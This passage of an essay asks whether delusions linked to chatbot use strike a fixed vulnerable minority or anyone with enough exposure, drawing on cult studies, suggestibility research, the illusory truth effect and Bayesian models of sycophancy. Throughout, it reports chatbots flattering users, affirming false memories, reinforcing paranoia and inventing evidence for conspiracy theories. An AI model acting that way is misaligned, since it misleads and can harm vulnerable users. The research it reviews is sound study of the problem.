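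The two sides disagree more about what to call the process than about those counts. Barker concluded that joining was much closer to rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing. For judging susceptibility, how many people would have made the same choice after the same treatment matters more than whether a convert "really" chose.

### What a 10% conversion rate implies

Exposure alone plainly doesn't convert most people, at least not at this dose. Nine in ten guests resisted a full-time effort by practised recruiters.

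It is tempting to go further and conclude that the other tenth were the susceptible ones. The liability-threshold model shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose that readiness to convert follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the workshop converts everyone above 1.28, which is 10% of guests. Now make the workshop more persuasive, so that it moves every guest up by a further 0.5. The share above the threshold becomes

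1 − Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = 22%.

A stronger workshop would still convert 10% if the original 10% were a fixed group, but could convert more if they weren't. Barker's result fits both hypotheses equally well because it gives the conversion rate at only one workshop strength.

We also can't get a dose-response curve by comparing guests who left early with those who stayed. Guests who found the lectures absurd went home, so the people with the most exposure were also the ones who liked it most.

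Evidence from people who didn't choose their exposure counts against the idea that enough exposure will convert anybody. Few of the prisoners Lifton and Schein studied seem to have changed their beliefs for good. Children born into the Unification Church had far more exposure than any workshop guest, from an age when people believe what their parents tell them, yet Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort had left the movement. Neither example is decisive, since a hostile interrogator isn't much like an affectionate host, and people can leave a church while keeping many of its beliefs.

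Barker's guests had chosen to come, so 10% is probably too high for the general population. If, for illustration, only one person in a hundred would accept an invitation to such a workshop, and nobody else could be converted, the rate among everyone invited would be 0.1%. But the rate among people without a mental illness was clearly not zero. Most joiners tested as fairly ordinary, which is evidence against any version of the fixed-subgroup hypothesis in which the subgroup is the mentally ill.

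The subgroup may not be fixed either. Joiners differed from other guests mainly in their circumstances, such as having few outside ties or not knowing what they wanted, and circumstances change. Imagine that 5% of people are in a susceptible period in any given year, and that each year is independent of the last. Over ten years,

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

of people would go through at least one such period. Real bad patches tend to recur in the same people, so the true figure would be lower. But a survey taken on a single day would find a small vulnerable minority and miss most of the people who will belong to it at some point. A workshop catches people only if they happen to meet a recruiter during a bad year, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day will still be using it when the bad year comes.

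### Cult recruitment and AI companions compared

An AI companion can provide some of what the recruiters did. The followers Lofland and Stark studied had to move house to get hourly access to a believer, whereas people can now talk to a chatbot at any hour on their phones. Chatbot sycophancy resembles the constant flattery at the workshops. Many users also form an emotional bond with a companion, and in the conversion studies such a bond often came before belief.

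A chatbot doesn't come with a group. In Lofland and Stark's account, when a new convert began to doubt, a firm believer was always nearby to help them through it. Members of a communal group who lose their faith may lose their home and all their friends. A chatbot user who starts to doubt can close the app, though this may be painful for someone who regards the companion as a partner.

A chatbot also doesn't physically isolate anyone. Users usually go on living among people they are attached to. The newly married student's attachment to his wife drew him out of Miss Lee's group while he still half believed. Such attachments can protect users, but only if the people close to them know what is going on. One of Lofland and Stark's converts was strongly attached to his mother in Germany, but didn't write to her about his new faith until months after he had accepted it. Conversations with a chatbot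 are private by default, so a husband or wife may not find out until the belief is firmly established.

Probably the most important difference between chatbots and cults is that chatbots have no fixed doctrine, which may make them more persuasive. The Unification Church had to convince its guests that Sun Myung Moon, a Korean businessman, was the new Messiah, and most people were never going to accept that. A chatbot can elaborate whatever idea the user brings, such as a theory of physics or a suspicion about the neighbours. The 90% of guests who rejected Moon's beliefs might have been more receptive to a chatbot that praised their own ideas.

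## Suggestibility and proneness to delusion as measured traits

The fixed-subgroup hypothesis requires a trait that vulnerable people share, and suggestibility is the obvious candidate. If suggestibility is a single, lasting trait, a short test could identify the people a chatbot might mislead before they start using one.

### Hypnotic suggestibility

The most widely used test is the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility. A group listens to a recording that induces hypnosis and then gives 12 suggestions, for instance that an arm has become too rigid to bend or that there is a fly nearby. Each person's score is the number of suggestions they afterwards report responding to. *HGSHS-5:G* (Zech, Riegel and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 studies with 1,963 participants and counted 11 of the 12 suggestions. Of these participants, 12% scored low (0 to 3), 57% medium (4 to 7) and 31% high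 (8 to 11). The pooled scores have a single peak, so any cutoff between suggestible people and everyone else is arbitrary.

The 31% figure does not represent the general population. Most participants were young, many were students, and the share in the high group ranged from 17% to 48% between studies. Results varied even more on a five-item version of the test. At a hypnosis meeting, 56% of people scored high, compared with 16% of patients and volunteers in studies unrelated to hypnosis. Of those patients and volunteers, 37% scored zero. Perhaps a large minority of people barely respond to suggestion, or perhaps people who haven't signed up for hypnosis don't want to cooperate with the test.

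A person's hypnotic suggestibility score changes little over decades. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989), in *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period*, retested 50 people who had taken a similar Stanford test as students around 1960. After 25 years, the old and new scores correlated at 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The median change was one point out of 12. The fixed-subgroup hypothesis requires this kind of stability, but the result supports it only if hypnotic suggestibility is related to believing a chatbot.

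### Leading questions and group pressure

A test from forensic psychology seems closer to the chatbot case. Gisli Gudjonsson developed the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale to assess how people might respond to police questioning. An examiner reads a short story aloud and then asks leading questions about it, such as whether a man was wearing a red shirt, even though the story mentioned no shirt. *Yield 1* is the number of false details the person accepts. The examiner then tells the person they made mistakes and repeats the questions. *Shift* is the number of answers that change, and *Yield 2* is the number of false details the person accepts the second time.

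Someone who agrees that the shirt was red may believe it, or may just want to please the examiner. Stein, Faerman and colleagues (2025) say in *Revisiting the domain of suggestion* that suggestible and compliant answers are mostly indistinguishable on this scale.

Such answers can still have consequences. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* describes an experiment in which a laboratory assistant weighed and measured participants professionally. A supposed supervisor then telephoned to say there had been complaints, and interviewers asked leading questions about the assistant's behaviour. Participants who went along with the questions were more willing to sign a false complaint that would get the assistant fired. But this doesn't show that a general trait predicts false accusations, since the researchers measured suggestibility with questions about the same incident.

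Conformity experiments measure how far people yield to others who are simply present. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after several actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. Participants followed the actors about a third of the time, although roughly a quarter never did. Conformity fell sharply if just one actor disagreed with the others, but a long private conversation with a chatbot usually has no dissenter. Thorley's *Memory conformity and suggestibility* found that one other person can be enough to produce conformity. People who answered second in a word-memory test tended to repeat an actor's answer, whether right or wrong.

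These tests don't all seem to measure one underlying trait. Stein and colleagues combined 55 correlations from 18 studies and found an average correlation of 0.07 between tests that use open suggestions and the Gudjonsson scale. The open-suggestion tests, with or without hypnosis, correlated with one another at 0.62. Versions of the Gudjonsson scale correlated with one another at 0.86, although this comes close to comparing a test with itself.

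With a correlation of 0.07, one score is practically useless for identifying people who would score high on the other. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top tenth for hypnotic suggestibility has about a 12% chance of being in the top tenth on the Gudjonsson scale, compared with 10% for a person chosen at random.

The 0.07 figure is based on only nine correlations, several of them from the same study. But Stein and colleagues also cite evidence of the same split in patients. People with dissociative disorders respond strongly to open suggestions and normally to leading questions, while people with psychosis show the reverse. The psychosis finding gives the fixed-subgroup hypothesis some support because it links an illness to accepting false information. But it could also reflect poor memory, since people who can't remember a story are less able to notice when a question about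 it is misleading.

### Implanted memories

Researchers have also tried to make people remember events that never happened. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* describes the original experiment, which Loftus and Pickrell published in 1995. For each of 24 students, a relative supplied three true childhood stories. The researchers added an invented one in which the student, aged about five, got lost in a shopping mall and an elderly woman found them crying. The invented story included real details, such as where the family usually shopped. The students wrote down what they remembered of each story and were then interviewed twice.

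Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2017), in *A mega-analysis of memory reports from eight peer-reviewed false memory implantation studies*, re-scored participants' reports from eight similar experiments by a common standard and found that about 30% had formed a false memory. The rate was 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details, the researchers asked people to imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it.

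These rates come from different studies, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. But if only a fixed group of people can form such memories, that group must include nearly half of the participants in the studies with the highest rate, far more than the small vulnerable minority proposed by the fixed-subgroup hypothesis.

*People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) argues that completely false memories are not easy to implant and that psychologists should be very cautious about generalising from these studies. Some of the students may also really have got lost once without their parents remembering it.

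In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and asked them questions about it, five of which were misleading. People interviewed by a chatbot that affirmed their wrong answers formed 1.7 times as many false memories as people who took a survey with the same questions, and more than three times as many as a control group. The affirmation therefore seems to have added to the effect of the misleading questions. However, the false memories concerned details of a stranger's crime, and participants had little reason to defend their own version of it.

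### How much one person varies

A trait score describes how someone usually responds, but the same person can be much easier to influence in some circumstances than in others.

One such circumstance is uncertainty. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* describes Gudjonsson and Clark's model, in which people accept a suggestion only if they are uncertain, trust the questioner and think they are expected to know the answer. Even then they can resist by saying "don't know". All three conditions depend partly on the situation. Allan Brooks, the recruiter who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, could not check what ChatGPT told him about mathematics. He would probably have noticed at once if it had been equally wrong about recruitment.

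Sleep loss also makes people more compliant. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues falsely accused 88 participants of losing data by pressing a forbidden key. When first asked to sign an admission, 50% of those who had been awake all night did so, compared with 18% of those who had slept. They may have signed without believing they were at fault, but *Experimental Sleep Deprivation Results in Diminished Perceptual Stability Independently of Psychosis Proneness* found that sleep loss also makes perception less stable, regardless of how prone to delusion a person is. In both experiments the researchers imposed the sleep loss, so it can't have been an early symptom of illness, as it might be in someone who talks to a chatbot all night.

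The evidence on stress is weaker. Linscott and van Os (2013), in *An updated and conservative systematic review and meta-analysis of epidemiological evidence*, identify stress as a predictor of psychotic experiences, along with cannabis, alcohol, employment and income. These are associations in surveys, and hearing voices is itself stressful, so the experiences may cause some of the stress.

### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

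The best dose-response data on belief come from experiments on repetition. People rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people obscure trivia statements, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each was. A week later, the participants rated how true these statements and some new ones were on a scale from 1 to 6. The first experiment had 51 participants and the second had 57.

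| Times shown in the first session | Average truth rating, experiment 1 | Average truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, seeing a statement once produced half of the total increase, and seeing it nine times produced 93%. Hassan and Barber conclude that belief rises with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount. This may overstate the effect of later repetitions. A logarithmic curve fitted to the five averages from the second experiment predicts a rise of 0.34 points between 9 and 27 showings, but the actual rise was 0.09.

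Repetition tended to raise truth ratings in about 85% of participants, and some of the exceptions must be noise, because each average came from only eight or ten statements. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a statement from the 50th percentile of truth ratings to about the 64th. They also report that cognitive ability makes little difference and that the effect persists even when people have the relevant knowledge. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found the effect for claims that contradict what people already think.

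Repetition therefore shifts beliefs in nearly everyone, but the shift is small. Ye and colleagues note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and most delusions are extremely implausible. Repetition can also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which readers of an interview saw the same claim about microcredit up to seven times. The repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. A chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user's own idea might not arouse that suspicion.

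The shape of the curve affects how much harm extra use would do. In the liability-threshold example in the first section, doubling everyone's use doubled the shift in liability from 0.5 to 1.0, and the additional cases per 100,000 people rose from about 380 to about 1,730. Now suppose instead that the shift grows logarithmically, as with repetition, and that it reaches 0.5 after 27 units of use. After 54 units it would be

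0.5 × ln(55) / ln(28) = 0.60,

which gives about 540 additional cases. The exposure hypothesis would still be true, but most of the harm would come early and heavy users would add little to it. Real conversations needn't follow this curve, because a chatbot doesn't just repeat a claim. It also supplies new arguments and details, and the user may become more committed with each one.

### Proneness to delusion

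Suggestibility may be the wrong trait to measure, since many users bring the idea to the chatbot themselves. The Peters Delusion Inventory measures how many delusion-like beliefs a person already has. It has 21 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you ever feel as if there is a conspiracy against you?" For each yes, the person rates their distress, preoccupation and conviction from 1 to 5. According to *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style*, the yes answers and ratings add up to a total between 0 and 336.

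*The neurobiology of schizotypy* reports that distress, rather than the number of beliefs, distinguishes healthy people's odd beliefs from clinical delusions. Screening chatbot users for distress could therefore miss someone who is delighted because they think they have revolutionised physics. One question used to measure proneness to delusion is whether things in magazines or on TV seem to have been written especially for you. A similar question about chatbots would not work, because a chatbot's replies are written especially for the user.

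Psychosis-like experiences are common. The Dutch NEMESIS survey of 7,076 people from the general population found at least one psychotic or psychosis-like symptom in 17.5%. A stricter count of hallucinations and delusions gave 4.2%, and 1.5% had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. Linscott and van Os combined results from 61 groups of people and found a prevalence of 7.2% for psychotic experiences. Among people who had these experiences, about 80% stopped having them and 7.4% went on to develop a psychotic disorder.

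Many researchers conclude that psychosis lies on a continuum with ordinary experience, as the liability-threshold model assumes, but they disagree about what kind of continuum it is. Mild experiences might resemble clinical symptoms without having the same causes, as a cough from dust can resemble one from tuberculosis. *Auditory Verbal Hallucinations in Persons With and Without a Need for Care* therefore distinguishes a continuum of symptoms from a structural continuum, in which the whole population forms a single group that varies only in degree. The main evidence for a structural continuum is that mild experiences and psychotic disorders have similar risk factors, including trauma, drug use and a family history of psychosis.

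*Functioning, symptom expression and risk along the psychosis continuum* (Butter, Shevlin and colleagues, 2023) divided 34,653 American adults into four groups: people with no psychotic experiences, people with experiences that didn't distress them, people with distressing ones, and people with a diagnosis. Functioning got steadily worse from the first group to the last. This pattern could come from a continuum, but it could also come from two distinct types of people, healthy and ill, mixed in different proportions. If healthy people average 50 on some scale of functioning and ill people average 30, a middle group that is one-quarter ill will average 45, even if nobody in it is halfway between healthy and ill.

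Some of the apparent continuum may also come from bad measurement. *The Translational Future of Stress Neurobiology and Psychosis Vulnerability* points out that questionnaires produce higher rates than interviews and may not be measuring psychosis at all. For example, people who say yes to a question about hearing voices may be thinking of a neighbour's radio. van Nierop, van Os and colleagues, in *Phenotypically Continuous With Clinical Psychosis, Discontinuous in Need for Care*, take the intermediate position that the reported experiences are continuous with psychosis but the need for care isn't.

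The surveys do not rule out that the continuum is only one of symptoms. If it is, a mildly odd belief in a healthy user may be a poor predictor of that person's risk of a delusion, and the fixed-subgroup hypothesis becomes more plausible.

### Could a test identify susceptible users in advance?

Suppose that a company tests 100,000 people before they start using its chatbot and flags the top-scoring 10%. As in the earlier example, 480 of them will have delusions, including about 100 who would have become ill without the chatbot. Assume that test scores and liability both follow bell curves and correlate at *r*. The average liability of the 480 is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the top tenth of scores begins at 1.28, so the share of cases that the test flags is roughly

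1 − Φ((1.28 − 2.9*r*) / √(1 − *r*²)).

| Correlation of score with liability | Cases flagged | Cases missed | Share of flagged people who become deluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flagging at random) | 50 | 430 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 400 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 160 | 320 | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 340 | 140 | 3.4% |

Nobody has measured how strongly questionnaire scores for these traits correlate with delusions that develop during chatbot use. A correlation of 0.3 would be respectable for a questionnaire, and 0.6 would be exceptional. At 0.3, the questionnaire would miss two-thirds of the cases, and more than 98% of the people it flagged would never become deluded. The people flagged would still have over three times the average risk, which might justify something simple and harmless such as an extra warning, but it would be hard to justify banning them from using chatbots.

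Attempts to predict psychosis in general have had a similar problem. Researchers interviewed members of a birth cohort at 18 and again at 24. Of the 19 people who met the clinical criteria for high risk at 18, four developed a psychotic disorder by 24. That is a very high rate, but 24 of the 28 new cases came from people who had not met the criteria.

The company would also have to keep repeating the test. Most psychotic experiences go away, and Linscott and van Os estimate that 2.5% of people have new ones each year. Someone who scored low when they signed up may be sleeping badly and under severe stress a year later.

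## Models of how a chatbot and a user reinforce a belief

Dohnány and colleagues think much of the risk arises during the conversation, through what they call bidirectional belief amplification. The user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies, the replies strengthen the belief, and the stronger belief shapes the next replies. A questionnaire that someone fills in before opening a chatbot can't measure how the conversation affects them.

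### How human biases and chatbot tendencies combine

Part of the theory is that chatbots learn to agree with users because companies fine-tune them on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias) and reasoning that reaches comforting conclusions (motivated reasoning). Fortune (2026) reported that in 2024 Anthropic attributed sycophancy partly to human preferences for sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. People also trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep them sycophantic.

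Within a conversation, a chatbot adapts to what the user has already written and can take on a role, such as fellow investigator of a plot, even if the user never meant to assign one. Users tend to attribute human qualities to a warm, fluent chatbot and to underestimate its sycophancy. They may therefore mistake its agreement for an independent opinion when it is mostly repeating theirs.

Dohnány and colleagues used simulated users to test how a chatbot and a user reinforce a belief. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker who suspected that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. A second copy played the chatbot, in one of six styles that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing, and a third rated the paranoia in each message. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, with coefficients of 0.37 for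 the chatbot's influence on the user and 0.45 for the user's influence on the chatbot.

This supports the theory's account of chatbots better than its account of people. A language model playing a worried employee adapts to its partner because language models do that, whereas a real employee might have lost interest or talked to a friend. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with mental health conditions to be most at risk, partly because people with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. But they think subtler amplification probably affects the general population.

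### A Bayesian model of the conversation

Chandra and colleagues removed the human biases altogether, to find out whether sycophancy could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time and voices doubt the other 30%.
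2. The bot privately draws two facts, such as the day's headlines about vaccines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards danger. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
3. The bot picks something to report. An impartial reply gives one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and the bot makes it up if neither fact will do.
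4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The share of sycophantic replies measures intensity, and the number of rounds measures exposure. A sycophantic reply supports whatever opinion the user has just voiced, even if it is the opposite of the one they voiced in the previous round, so the bot doesn't promote any particular belief.

A fact that points towards danger is (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. Each reply of this kind therefore multiplies the user's odds on danger by 1.5, and each reply that points towards safety divides them by 1.5. The user starts at even odds. After twelve more replies for danger than for safety, the odds are

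1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1,

which is a confidence of 99.2%. Eleven replies would leave the user at 98.9%, just short of the 99% that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic. No single reply was strong evidence, and twelve messages could easily fit into one evening.

The feedback arises because the user's confidence in an opinion determines how often they voice it. One bot reply supporting danger makes the user 60% confident of danger, so they voice that opinion 60% of the time and give the bot more chances to affirm it. Once replies supporting danger outnumber those against it by five, the user voices the opinion 88% of the time.

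Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates. With an impartial bot, very few users spiralled, meaning they reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. Significantly more spiralled at a sycophancy rate of 10%, and half did at 100%. To test whether sycophancy, and not just false information, was responsible, the researchers also simulated a bot that made up facts at random. This bot caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every rate.

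### How sycophantic are real chatbots?

As a realistic sycophancy rate, Chandra and colleagues cite the 50% to 70% that Fanous and colleagues measured across several leading AI models. Working through Chandra and colleagues' model with a sycophancy rate of 60% and no limit on conversation length gives a spiral rate of about 36%.

That measurement may be too high for this purpose. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a narrower figure from the same study, that in only 14.7% of cases a model abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagreed. At that rate, about 6% of users would spiral. The study's questions were medical and mathematical, though, and a chatbot might change its answer more readily when the question is whether someone's colleagues dislike them.

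The difference matters because the Bayesian model has a tipping point. Consider a user who is already almost certain that vaccines are dangerous and says so every time. The share of replies that support this belief is the sycophancy rate *s* plus two-fifths of the rest:

*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*).

This exceeds one half when *s* is above 1/6, or about 17%. Below that rate, true facts eventually correct even a convinced user's false belief, but above it, further conversation with the same bot strengthens the belief.

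### Truthful bots and informed users

Chandra and colleagues found that stopping the bot from making things up reduced the number of spirals in their simulations but did not eliminate them. The sycophantic bot could report only true facts, but it still chose which one. When vaccines are safe, there is a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance that at least one of the two facts points towards danger, and the bot can report that one. The restriction raises the tipping point from 17% to about 42%, which is still below the 50% to 70% that Fanous and colleagues measured. At a sycophancy rate of 60%, it lowers the long-run spiral rate from 36% to about 8%.

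Another remedy, warning the user, helped much more. Chandra and colleagues' informed users fully understood how the bot worked, except for its sycophancy rate, which they had to infer as they went along. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, notes that the chart's axis reaches only 1.5% for informed users, compared with 60% for naive ones. But at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot. At higher rates they became rarer again, because constant flattery is easy to detect. Informed users did worse with the truthful sycophant than with the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

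The low rates for informed users follow from a general result in probability. Someone who starts at even odds and understands their source correctly can reach odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a falsehood at most one time in 99. Here, this limit applies to the average frequency across all the sycophancy rates the user considers possible. The naive users exceeded it because they mistook a sycophantic bot for an impartial one. The high rates occur only in Bayesians who make this mistake, although the paper's title says that sycophancy causes spirals "even in ideal Bayesians".

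Many real users probably make that mistake, and recognising it doesn't always help. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed the sycophancy became more sceptical, while others found it acceptable or even welcome. Even a small increase in risk could harm many people, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million.

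### Why identical users end up with different beliefs

All 10,000 simulated users start with the same belief and reason in the same way. When the chatbot is fully sycophantic, half become convinced of the falsehood and half of the truth, and chance alone determines which. In the model, a user who happens to voice the false opinion in the opening message ends up deluded about 74% of the time, compared with 26% for a user who happens to voice the true one.

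In the simulation, most users can be fine even though nobody has a special vulnerability. This weakens a common argument for the fixed-subgroup hypothesis, that chatbots can't be dangerous to ordinary people because most users are fine. However, Chandra and colleagues assumed that users were identical, so their result shows only that a vulnerable subgroup isn't necessary.

The model doesn't support the strongest form of the exposure hypothesis either. At a sycophancy rate of 60%, about 64% of users never spiral, however long they talk. They become surer of the truth, because the bot flatters correct opinions too. More conversation about the same question soon stops producing new cases. New questions are another matter. If a user is undecided about three unrelated things and talks each one through with the bot, the chance of at least one spiral is

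1 − 0.64³ = 74%.

Differences between users matter more in a model by Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. They describe belief by its log-odds *H*, which is zero when the user is undecided and positive when the user leans towards the delusion. For a user with no prior leaning, *H* changes at the rate

*aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*.

The first term is the push from flattery. Its strength, *a*, is the product of how strongly the bot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. The second term is the user's natural return to doubt, which has strength *r*. When *H* is near zero, sinh *H* is almost equal to *H*, so the push is stronger than the return only if *a* is greater than 2*r*.

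With a given bot, people whose liking for flattery is below a critical level are safe at any exposure, as the fixed-subgroup hypothesis predicts. But the critical level, and therefore the susceptible subgroup, depends on the bot. If a company makes its bot echo users twice as strongly, the critical level halves, and everyone above the new level is susceptible.

Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily make a belief near-certain or permanent. Belief settles at about 90% confidence at twice the critical value and reaches 99% only at nearly eleven times that value. Ghosh and colleagues also show that strong enough outside evidence can bring a trapped user back. Nobody has measured any of these quantities in people.

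### Confidence without information

Batista and Griffiths get a similar result with a milder kind of sycophancy. Their bot supplies examples that would be typical if the user's stated hypothesis were true, rather than picking the most flattering fact. The user mistakes these examples for samples of the real world.

Suppose that a user is 60% confident of a falsehood and that the evidence has the same strengths as before. The user voices the falsehood 60% of the time, so the chance that the next example supports it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A supporting example raises the user's confidence to 69.2%, and a contrary one lowers it to 50%. The average afterwards is

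0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%,

exactly where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. Across a population, average belief never moves towards the truth or away from it, while each person becomes more and more certain of something. A survey that tracked only average opinion would conclude that the chatbot had no effect. They also found overconfidence of this kind in real people, in a rule-discovery experiment.

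### Firm beliefs, repeated evidence and other people

These simulated users are easier to mislead than most people, partly because they start out undecided. Chandra and colleagues mention that a firmer initial belief in the truth lowers the spiral rate, and the reduction is large. The following figures come from the same steps as before, with a naive user, a bot that can make things up and a sycophancy rate of 60%.

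| Initial confidence in the falsehood | Net affirming replies needed to reach 99% | Users who eventually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 0.2% |
| 25% | 15 | 5% |
| 50% | 12 | 36% |
| 90% | 6 | 98% |

A user who is 90% sure of the truth usually says so, and the bot affirms it. Whether this protects users from coming to believe the falsehood depends on the kind of sycophancy. In Batista and Griffiths' model, users' average confidence in the falsehood can't change, so if everyone starts at 10% and eventually becomes certain one way or the other, 10% of users end up certain of the falsehood.

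Initial confidence varies by topic as well as by person, so the people susceptible in this way are not a fixed group. But differences in initial confidence don't explain the strangest delusions. Someone who gives the idea of living in a false universe one chance in a million would need 46 net affirming replies, and would hardly ever voice the idea. To reach Torres's belief, a user would have to accept a series of smaller claims, each fairly plausible to someone who had accepted the one before.

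The simulated users also treat every reply as fresh evidence. If each further affirming reply instead counted for 10% less than the last, even an endless run would add up to only ten full-strength replies, raising an undecided user's confidence to at most 98.3%. With a 5% discount, the user would pass 99% after 17 replies. A small difference in how quickly people discount repetition can therefore determine whether a spiral is possible. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports a related effect in AI models trained to give less weight to reports that merely pass on earlier ones. In a simulated loop with human relays, this training reduced the drift caused by feedback, and the resulting errors, by 65% to 91%. People discount repetition less reliably, as the experiments on the illusory truth effect showed, and a chatbot can supply new details with each reply.

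Most people also hear from others besides the chatbot. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) simulated 1,000 users who influence one another while each also talks to a sycophantic bot. Without intervention, the network kept its false belief because everyone's neighbours were being misled too. Putting a few well-informed people in the best-connected positions brought the average belief back to reality. This result is partly built into the model, because these "teachers" ignore everyone else and move steadily towards the truth. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves that a group whose members trust one another enough will settle on a confident falsehood. In a group of 101, this happens if people and the AI discount each other's opinions by less than a factor of ten. The proof leaves out fact-checking, which works against this outcome.

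Neither model quite fits someone like Torres, who thought he lived in a false universe. Such a person's friends usually haven't been told the same thing, so they could help him more than the simulated neighbours could, provided he tells them what he believes.

### The amplification spiral

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose that a belief might grow in small steps when three features of chatbots combine. They call this an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one. The first feature is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's wording and style. The second is hyperpersonalized generation, in which the chatbot produces new material from the user's ideas and history. The third is sycophancy.

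One of their examples shows why they separate the last two. A man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt. Agreeing that the receipt deserved analysis was sycophantic. But ChatGPT then reportedly found references in it to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a bot can only make the user more certain of an answer to the question they began with. Here the chatbot added new claims, each of which could become the starting point for the next exchange.

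*AI Psychosis* (2026) fits this account. It found that long conversations with AI can amplify delusion-related language. The effect is stronger for themes that interpret events, such as threat or grandiosity, than for themes that describe experiences. However, this doesn't show that users' beliefs changed, because a user may write more dramatically without becoming more convinced.

Sycophancy may also increase as the spiral goes on. Augustin and colleagues cite evidence from Dubois and colleagues that models are more sycophantic when users state their beliefs with more certainty and in the first person. Chandra and colleagues kept the sycophancy rate fixed within each conversation, but Gallacher extended their model by letting the rate respond to the user's satisfaction. Ghosh and colleagues report that this made spirals develop faster. *The Dynamics of Delusion* models this kind of two-way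 influence in real transcripts.

Augustin and colleagues call their proposal "a model of process, not of individual or population risk". It doesn't explain why only a minority of users are affected, and they say no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They think vulnerability may work differently in different people. In someone who already has a psychotic illness, the chatbot may amplify existing symptoms by acting on known biases such as jumping to conclusions. For someone who was previously healthy, they think a better comparison is with conspiracy beliefs and cults, which are driven mainly by social influence and the absence of dissent. If they are right, a screening test based on the symptoms of schizophrenia would miss almost everyone in the second group.

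## Experiments with a single conversation

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a chatbot moved real people's beliefs in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Studies with simulated users can show that a belief spiral is possible, but they can't measure how far a real person moves. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each one a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. The chatbot was free to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

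The conversations were short. People sent four or five messages on average, and in the first experiment the median conversation took about five minutes.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average belief in the theory started at about 55, then rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so when belief rose, it was nearly always belief in a false theory.

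| Model | Change when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
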